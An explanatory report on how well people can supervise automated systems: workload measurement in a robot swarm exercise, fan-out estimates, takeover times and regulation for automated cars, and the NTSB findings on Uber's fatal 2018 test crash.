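The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up the speed, volume and pitch of their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. An algorithm took 30-second stretches of each signal and calculated the average, the variation, and whether the signal was rising or falling. Separate neural networks used these figures to estimate cognitive, auditory, speech and physical workload.

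The algorithm then combined the components with equal weight and produced an overall estimate every five seconds. An estimate of 25 or less counted as underload, and 60 or more as overload. These limits and the neural networks came from earlier laboratory work, in which the networks were trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft.

Visual workload should have been the fifth measured component. But the team's eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so the researchers filled the gap with an average from a computer model of the laboratory task. They did the same for speech on the days when the microphone data were missing:

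Overall workload = 100 × (measured components + model averages for missing ones) ÷ 70.4

Dividing by 70.4, the highest value in the laboratory model, puts the result on a scale of about 0 to 100. A fixed average cannot rise when more robots appear on the display. This is a serious gap, because one of the two commanders gave visual workload 35 of the 100 points, more than any other kind. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) describes a later laboratory experiment that did include an eye tracker.

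The noise meter also malfunctioned in every shift. Only five shifts produced any good readings, and in those shifts good readings made up only 21.9 per cent of the data. The researchers replaced the bad readings with random values drawn from around the average of the good ones, and used these values in estimating both auditory and cognitive workload.

A fixed average also cannot fall when the commander has nothing to do. On 18 November, one commander was idle while waiting for the other to launch a mission plan, but the estimate was still about 36. So although none of the estimates in the exercise counted as underload, they provide little evidence about it. Underload matters because people are bad at watching a quiet display.

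### Overload and its causes

Adams and colleagues obtained 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377, or 3.1 per cent, counted as overload. (They give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Adams's university, Oregon State, announced that one person could supervise more than 100 robots "without subjecting the individual to an undue workload". Adams was more careful, saying in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the estimate crossed the threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time".

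Workload varied widely around the average. Eight of the 12 shifts included some overload. While the visitors were watching on 16 November, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent after they had left. To keep as many robots moving as possible, the commander started to free blocked robots by hand instead of waiting for them to free themselves. The highest estimate of the exercise, 70.2, came seven minutes into this shift, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out.

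The longest spell of overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came from technical failures rather than the number of drones in the air. The radio network had failed, and the commander was trying to issue orders to 30 simulated vehicles while the system kept breaking down. Later in that shift, at 13:31, the team launched real drones in strong wind, and some began to fall almost at once. The headset display was not receiving their positions, and the commander could not give orders until that was fixed. The commander began recalling the failing type of drone at 13:37, a delay that a faster or less busy commander could not have avoided.

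The commanders' accounts are consistent with this. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick them one by one for every order. At one point, this commander had to select only simulated drones from a launch area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people there. At another, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, and the commander described the work as "flying blind". Both commanders also mentioned the effort of talking to colleagues outside the headset.

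Overload therefore tended to come when something had gone wrong, which is also when an intervention is most likely to be urgent. A low average over 17 hours is weak evidence that the commander could cope at those moments. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but they do not compare mistakes or delays above the threshold with those below it, so we cannot tell whether 60 was the point at which this job became too much.

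The number of robots was a poor predictor of estimated workload. The shift with the highest average estimate, 51.9, was held in a hotel conference room because of rain, and the commander had 26 simulated vehicles. Three days later, the same commander had about 90 real vehicles in the field, and the estimate averaged 43.1. The commander's own ratings were higher for the field shift (37) than for the hotel shift (22). Speech data were missing for the hotel shift, which may have inflated the model's estimate. Even so, a test team that used only one of the two measures would have had no way to tell whether it had ranked the shifts correctly.

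### Fan-out: how many robots can one person handle?

Planners would like to know in advance how many machines to give one person, whether that person is a fighter pilot with drone escorts or a remote worker who helps driverless cars. The best-known estimate is called *fan-out*. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

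Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can run by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help. While it runs, the supervisor has time to help four others, so she can handle 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 robots.

This assumes that she turns to each robot the moment it needs her. But a robot may have to wait because she is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 15 seconds, the result falls to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

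In the simulation used to test the idea, one person supervised four military drones. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. The largest share of the waiting came from lost situation awareness, when operators did not realise that a drone needed them. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent with highly automated drones that called on the operator only in exceptional cases.

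Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that waiting time also varies, with robots waiting longer when the operator is busier. Each additional robot can thus lengthen the wait for all the others, and the simple formula does not account for this.

A supervisor with five robots, the formula's limit, would also be busy all the time, because she would spend 5 × 15 = 75 seconds of every 75 seconds helping them. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay within 70 per cent, she could supervise only three robots, even with no waiting.

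A commander with a low average workload can still receive several calls at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests with one robot that an operator looking after ten robots in training would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages set no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Neglect time is hard to measure because it depends on the operator as well as the robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first timed how long simulated robots could keep going alone in a maze. These times were too high, because people often stepped in early when they did not trust a robot or saw a dead end before the robot detected it. Olsen and Wood then gave each person 18 robots and counted how many were active on average. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a way round.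 In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots was 9.1. The number of robots that the same people could handle with the same controls therefore varied widely with the robot and the task.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage alone from the time the operator thinks it can. The actual time sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In the paper's experiment, both common formulas overestimated how many robots an operator could manage.

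The OFFSET commander could handle far more robots than these formulas seem to allow because fan-out applies to robots that work separately. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, assume that their robots perform independent tasks. In the swarm, one order could go to a whole group, and the software decided which robots would carry it out. If a commander takes a minute to send out 60 robots, the interaction time is one second per robot. If each robot instead needed 15 seconds of individual help, a commander with 100 robots could return to each one only every 25 minutes, which is longer than the drones' battery life of 10 to 20 minutes.

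The swarm result is therefore consistent with fan-out. The commander was handling a modest number of groups and orders, and the formula would have to count those instead of robots. Adams and colleagues did not measure neglect or interaction times, so nobody can calculate fan-out from their data. But the commanders' complaints fit the formula well. They struggled when the automatic selection failed and they had to deal with robots one at a time, which is the situation the formula describes.

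### Newer experiments with changing and growing fleets

Robots kept dropping out of the OFFSET swarm and rejoining it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect an observer in an online study, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

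Compared with when the number of drones stayed the same, people tended to rate their workload as equal or higher after a small cut and equal or lower after a small increase. Neither effect appeared when the change was large. The differences were modest, and software would normally detect a missing drone. Still, if the effect carries over to real missions, a commander who has just lost a few robots may not feel that the workload has dropped.

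In a more realistic study, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, used a mixed reality headset to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers froze each seven-minute mission three times to ask SAGAT questions. Afterwards, the pilots rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 to 10 and is based on spare mental capacity.

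| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (Bedford scale) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situational awareness. Their data better support the lower number, because nearly all of the loss in awareness of the drones' status came between five and ten drones. One pilot said, "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". The exact values are uncertain because the study had only six pilots.

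A client who judged the system only by how much of the buildings it inspected would choose fifteen drones, even though the pilots knew least about the condition of that fleet. Multiplying the points per drone by the number of drones gives about 198 points for five drones, 382 for ten and 482 for fifteen, out of 532 in the whole area. Some of the drop per drone at fifteen may have occurred because there was little left to inspect.

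## Taking back control of a self-driving car: takeover times and the ten-second rule

A driver in a self-driving car has only one machine to look after, but may get just a few seconds' notice before having to control it by hand. Conditionally automated cars drive themselves under set conditions, such as on a motorway, and signal the driver to take over all of the driving when they reach their limits. Until then the driver is out of the loop and may do something else, such as watch a film, whereas users of ordinary driver assistance must watch the road continuously.

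Researchers call this signal a takeover request. The time budget ends when the car reaches its limit, such as the end of the motorway or a crash blocking the lane. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input. Testers can check whether the takeover time fits inside the budget, but the result depends on how they measure takeover time and on what the driver still has to do after that first input.

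### From the request to the first deliberate input

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when her car detects a crash ahead and beeps seven seconds before it would hit the wreck. The times below are invented.

| Time since the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | She looks up at the road |
| 1.8 seconds | She puts her hands on the steering wheel |
| 3.3 seconds | She turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees |
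| 5.5 seconds | The car has left the blocked lane |
| 7.0 seconds | The car would have hit the wreck |

The driver's takeover time is either 1.8 or 3.3 seconds, depending on the definition. The international standard ISO 21959 ends the interval at the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) found that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some stop the clock when the driver physically re-engages with the controls, for example by taking hold of the wheel or pressing a button. Others wait for the first conscious input, which they usually define as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way.

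Liang and colleagues prefer the second end point. They cite experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in each scenario, probably because this is largely a reflex. A tester who stops timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel might therefore conclude that heavy traffic makes no difference, even though drivers holding the wheel are still deciding where to go. The second end point also has a weakness, because a startled driver can jerk the wheel more than 2 degrees without meaning to.

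Measuring takeover time from the request can also be misleading. In one experiment, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request, so some could have taken over before timing began.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They collected 520 takeover times, each the average for a group of drivers in one experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The distribution is right-skewed, with most averages fairly short and a few very long.

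The drivers with the longest average takeover time had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it, so their average is a poor measure of how fast people can act. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between drivers' ability to take over quickly and their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing one laboratory's results with another's.

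| Comparison within the same study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Sound added to a purely visual request | −1.41 seconds |
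| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | +1.19 seconds |

The last two figures come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no clear effect, although the studies compared groups as far apart as 23 and 67 years old. Older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in other tasks.

Practice makes these results harder to apply to real roads. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the averages include practised takeovers. A car owner who gets one request every few months is more like a participant in the first trial than in the ninth. The averages also leave out people who never responded. These cases matter most for safety, and omitting them makes the average takeover time look shorter.

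Only five of the studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite a separate set of 1,143 real-car takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall mean was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because they know they can't get hurt. But if the manufacturers used trained test drivers who were watching the road, as is usual in such trials, the shorter time would be a poor guide to how fast an owner can put down a book and start driving.

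### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Speed is only one aspect of a takeover. Testers also measure its quality, often starting with time to collision:

Time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed

A car 50 metres from a wreck and approaching it at 25 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Testers record the lowest time to collision during the takeover, and a higher minimum means a wider margin. They also measure sideways acceleration, which shows how sharply the driver swerved, and deceleration, which shows how hard the driver braked. They may also record how well the car kept to its lane, whether it hit anything, and how safe the driver felt. Liang and colleagues found 38 such indicators in the literature and no agreed standard for combining them.

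The indicators can conflict. Suppose two drivers are each asked to take over at 100 km/h, seven seconds from a wreck. The first brakes as hard as he can after 1.5 seconds, so his time to collision never falls below 5.5 seconds. The second takes 3.5 seconds, looks in her mirror and moves smoothly into the next lane, coming within two seconds of the wreck. The first driver does better on both takeover time and time to collision, but a lorry close behind him might not be able to stop.

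Several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found this pattern of fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a high mental workload. A short takeover time may just mean that the situation was dangerous. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should try to give drivers enough time, and should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

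*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examines what predicts the speed and the quality of a takeover. In a simulator, 57 drivers each made nine motorway takeovers, with a crash ahead and a seven-second time budget. The researchers varied the traffic and gave the drivers a memory task. The drivers watched a blue box move around a screen and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive movements. Takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, the driver's capability minus the demands of the task.

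This suggests that an alert driver may take the wheel promptly but still drive badly if the traffic is too demanding. The evidence is limited because the researchers measured awareness partly with SART-style ratings that drivers gave after each takeover, and drivers who had just reacted quickly may have felt more aware because of it. The researchers also discarded 16 of the 513 takeovers because the driver either took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched the car to manual. That makes sense in a study of what influences performance, but testers assessing safety should count drivers who forget the button, because they have failed to take over.

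*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared how drivers responded to a moving pedestrian and a stationary crash while they had a conversation, did a memory task or did nothing else. The type of hazard affected how people drove more than the extra tasks did, and the pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than the crash. Tests that use only a stationary crash, as in the six experiments behind one widely used prediction model, may therefore overestimate how well drivers would perform on a city street.

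### How many drivers would miss the deadline?

An average takeover time doesn't show how many people need much longer. Liang and colleagues' review includes a group of older drivers who had been reading before the request to take over. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.84 seconds.

To estimate how many drivers like them would miss a deadline, we need to assume a shape for the distribution. Response times cannot fall below zero but can be very long, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a reasonable choice. The bell curve's spread σ and centre μ follow from the mean and standard deviation:

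σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 ÷ 4.33)²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln(4.33) − 0.166 ÷ 2 = 1.383

The natural logarithm of a ten-second deadline is 2.303, which is (2.303 − 1.383) ÷ 0.407 = 2.26 standard deviations above the centre. About 1.2 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The last column of the table gives the results if the times, rather than their logarithms, follow a bell curve.

| Deadline | Share of drivers who need longer (lognormal) | Share who need longer (ordinary bell curve) |
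|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 16% | 18% |
| 8 seconds | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The two curves nearly agree at six seconds but differ more than tenfold at ten. Testers usually publish only a mean and a standard deviation, which are not enough to determine which curve is right. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 group averages better than a normal one, but individual times may not follow the same curve as group averages. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish every takeover time so that others can examine the slow cases directly.

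The calculation also treats the group's mean and standard deviation as exact. The situation was not urgent and traffic was light, so some drivers may have taken their time and might have been faster in an emergency. A curve fitted to people who were awake also cannot predict how often a driver will be asleep.

A driver who meets the deadline also needs enough time left to steer round the wreck. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that compared intervals of three, four, five and six seconds between the driver's first input and reaching the obstacle. Four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' limit. If these older drivers needed the same margin, a ten-second budget would leave them only six seconds to take over, and about 1 in 6 would be too late, compared with 1 in 80 if the tester counts any takeover within ten seconds as a success.

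### How many trials would it take?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by experiment that fewer than 1 per cent of takeovers fail. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The manufacturer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

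A manufacturer needs 299 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If one driver fails, it needs 473 trials in total, and must have planned for that possibility in advance. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure.

Many takeover studies have about 20 participants. If each takes over once and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the same confidence level.

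The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that the drivers and situations represent those on the road. Thirty people who each take over ten times don't provide 300 independent trials, because one slow person may fail repeatedly and people get faster with practice. A manufacturer would need about 300 different people, each facing an unexpected takeover request for the first time. The result would also apply only to the conditions tested, so a trial with stationary wrecks in daylight wouldn't show how often drivers fail when the hazard is a pedestrian at night.

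### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Car makers in many countries need official approval before they can sell a model. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorway-type roads. Countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle regulations. Regulation No. 157 came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes.

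The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The first warning combines a visual signal with sound or vibration. Within four seconds, the car must escalate the warning and, if it is moving, add vibration or a similar physical cue.

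Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. If the driver hasn't taken over, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this, but after a severe failure it may start immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve, whatever the driver is doing.

The driver therefore normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop, though some hazards may be less than ten seconds away. If the driver misses the deadline, the car slows down under its own control, so a slow takeover is much less dangerous than in an experiment where the car drives into the wreck. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard, so the share of drivers who miss the deadline still matters.

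At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Under the regulation, the stop should normally be no harsher than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate adds nine seconds and 163 metres. A car that holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins would therefore have to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before the end of the motorway.

The car must also check throughout the journey that the driver can respond. She must be in her seat with the belt fastened. The car must treat her as unavailable unless, in the past 30 seconds, it has detected at least two separate signs that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it no longer detects these signs, it warns her, then issues a transition demand within 15 seconds.

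These checks can catch a driver who has fallen asleep or climbed into the back. They are a poor measure of situation awareness, because someone absorbed in a film also blinks and moves her head. If she takes over only by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation requires the car to confirm that she is attentive before it gives up control, for example by checking that she is looking mainly at the road. This is a stricter end point than "hands on the wheel", but it still doesn't show that she understands what she sees.

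UNECE also requires the car to switch off whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens as soon as it issues a takeover demand. It leaves the rules on drivers' behaviour to each country. Drivers therefore have to put down a phone or book themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device was among the largest causes of delay in taking over.

Before a car is approved, an independent testing body called a technical service tests its lane keeping, following and collision avoidance on a track, tries it in traffic and audits the manufacturer's safety analysis. The manufacturer must also demonstrate the functions that involve the driver. For example, a person in the driver's seat can ignore a demand to take over while the testers check that the warnings escalate and the car stops. This tests how the car handles an unresponsive driver, but not how many ordinary drivers would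 fail to respond or how well the others would drive after taking over. The approval therefore assumes that ten seconds is long enough for drivers to take over, and relies on the automatic stop if that assumption is wrong.

Few models have used this kind of approval. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. Availability varies by country and model year, and technical approval doesn't determine what the driver may legally do. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* has a separate section for vehicles listed as self-driving in Great Britain.

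### Fixed or adaptive time budgets

A fixed time budget is easy to explain to drivers and easy to test, but hard to choose. Seven seconds is common in experiments with distracted drivers, but Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers given seven seconds had low situation awareness, and another suggesting that it might be too short for most drivers in real conditions. Researchers recommend budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. They tested different people in different situations and judged success differently. Some looked at collisions, while others asked people what they preferred. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

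Liang and colleagues therefore favour adaptive budgets, which the car would set for each takeover:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time the driver needs to carry out the manoeuvre after the first input, plus a margin for error. Liang and colleagues used the budgets recommended by ten studies to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The car might predict a takeover time of two seconds and add a five-second buffer for an alert driver on an empty road, or predict five seconds and add eight for someone reading in heavy traffic.

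The car would need to make the prediction before it issues the request. It could use its own sensors to judge the traffic and a camera to see where the driver is looking. Heart monitors might add information about her mental state, but Liang and colleagues consider them optional because movement and other noise disturb the signal. Prediction errors are most dangerous when the driver is slower than she appears, and the adaptive budget is supposed to protect those drivers.

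The formula is also circular, because the car calculates the budget from the driver's takeover time, but drivers take longer when they have a longer budget. In one experiment in the review, the average takeover time rose from 2.10 seconds with a five-second budget to 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget. Prediction is still possible, but the car would have to predict how the driver will respond to a particular budget, which is harder than estimating how fast she is.

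Liang and colleagues propose that giving drivers more time to take over improves results up to a point, after which results get worse. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, particularly if they can't see anything wrong. The researchers present this pattern as a hypothesis for others to test, and they expect the decline to be moderate because safety stays high while comfort and efficiency suffer. This favours a generous minimum, since too little time can cause a crash, while too much is mostly a nuisance unless drivers start to ignore the requests.

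Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, are more willing to shorten the time budget. They tested budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds in a simulator with rural and urban roads. They suggest longer budgets for harmless events in complex surroundings, and shorter ones for hazardous events in simple surroundings. They measured response time up to when the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel, so their results are not directly comparable with times measured to the first steering movement. The timing study had 37 participants, enough to compare average responses but far too few to show that a shorter budget would be safe for the slowest 1 per cent of drivers.

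On this evidence, the best rule is a fixed minimum warning time that the car can extend but never reduce. Regulation 157 already allows something close to this, because the automatic stop normally can't start until ten seconds after the warning, and a car may warn the driver earlier. How much earlier depends mainly on what the car can detect. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors, or radio links through which cars could warn each other of a crash beyond the next bend.

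An adaptive system would also need more testing than a fixed one, because testers would have to check its predictions as well as the takeover, especially for people whose appearance or behaviour makes the camera's readings inaccurate. After a crash, investigators would need a record of how much time the car gave the driver and why.

### The new regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted rules for a much wider range of self-driving vehicles, including ones with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules come as two parallel texts because some countries, including the United States, belong to a different treaty from the one behind Regulation 157.

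Draft UN Regulation 185, the text for countries that use the older approval system, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The earliest adoption date is therefore the end of January 2027.

The new rules require a manufacturer to have a safety management system and to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the drafting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*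 (2026).

Some vehicles under the new rules will still hand control to a person, whom the drafters call the fallback user. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the U.S. road safety regulator NHTSA, lists the safety of interactions between user and system among the subjects of the parallel text. One drafting paper at GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would allow certain systems to hand over control when a person directing traffic gives instructions. This handover is harder for the fallback user than one at the end of a motorway, because she has to understand the instructions as well as work out where the other cars are.

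Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns the user's gaze. It divides the area relevant to driving into zones, such as the windscreen, mirrors and side windows, and says that a glance at one zone may be enough in some situations but not in others. When a driver has to change lanes, checking which zones they have looked at would be more informative than checking only whether their eyes are open.

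A safety case lets manufacturers present evidence that Regulation 157 does not demand, such as a trial with hundreds of first-time users, but it also allows weaker evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless independent reviewers assess them. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, adds that a vehicle's technical ability to drive does not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely.

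Data from the road could eventually show how ordinary owners respond to takeover requests when they aren't expecting a test, which simulators can't do. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether the system had asked the driver to intervene or had begun to bring the vehicle to a safe stop, and wants manufacturers to report the miles driven under automation. Regulators would also need the total number of takeover requests, including those that ended without a crash, to calculate how often takeovers fail.

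## The safety driver in Uber's fatal test crash

Safety drivers, who sit in self-driving cars while developers test them on public roads, often get no signal, such as a takeover request, that something has changed. They have to notice that the car is about to make a mistake and correct it in time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a safety driver's phone was streaming a television show when the test car, which belonged to the ride-hailing company Uber, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

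The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes, not to establish legal liability. For *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its investigators had the car's sensor logs and video of the driver, so they could compare what the car detected with where she was looking.

### The last six seconds

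The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
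| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches repeatedly between unknown object and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle fully in the car's path, too late to steer round it; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
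| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its drivers for such crossings on a closed course with motorised dummies.

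Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react, so the design depended on the driver having already seen the danger.

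### The barriers Uber removed

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off in self-driving mode because its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track, the standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

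Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars, and argued that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's drivers, working alone, sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. In the fatal crash, a second person could have spotted Herzberg or told the driver to put her phone away.

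The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg would have been within a driver's normal field of view. Investigators calculated that the driver could have stopped before reaching her by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. That is a reasonable amount of time for an alert person, but leaves little to spare. Drivers in the manufacturers' real-car trials took over in 1.14 seconds on average, but they were responding to a signal. The board based its estimate on the layout of the road and the car's brakes. Nobody had tested how many of Uber's drivers would notice a pedestrian and brake in that time.

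### What Uber knew about its drivers

Uber required its safety drivers to be at least 21, with one to three years' driving experience and a fairly clean record. They trained for at least three weeks in a classroom, on a closed course and on the road, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. These requirements help establish whether someone can drive, but not whether they can keep watching for hours while a car drives itself well.

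The driver in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had never reprimanded her, and had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

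Uber's cameras recorded all this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found an offence, so it could not calculate how common phone use was. Reviewing a random sample of each driver's footage would have shown this.

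Even then, Uber would not have known whether the drivers who watched the road would intervene in time. To find out, it could have sent a dummy across their path on a closed track after an hour of uneventful driving. The dummies in its training course were a weaker test, because trainees practising for hazards presumably expected them.

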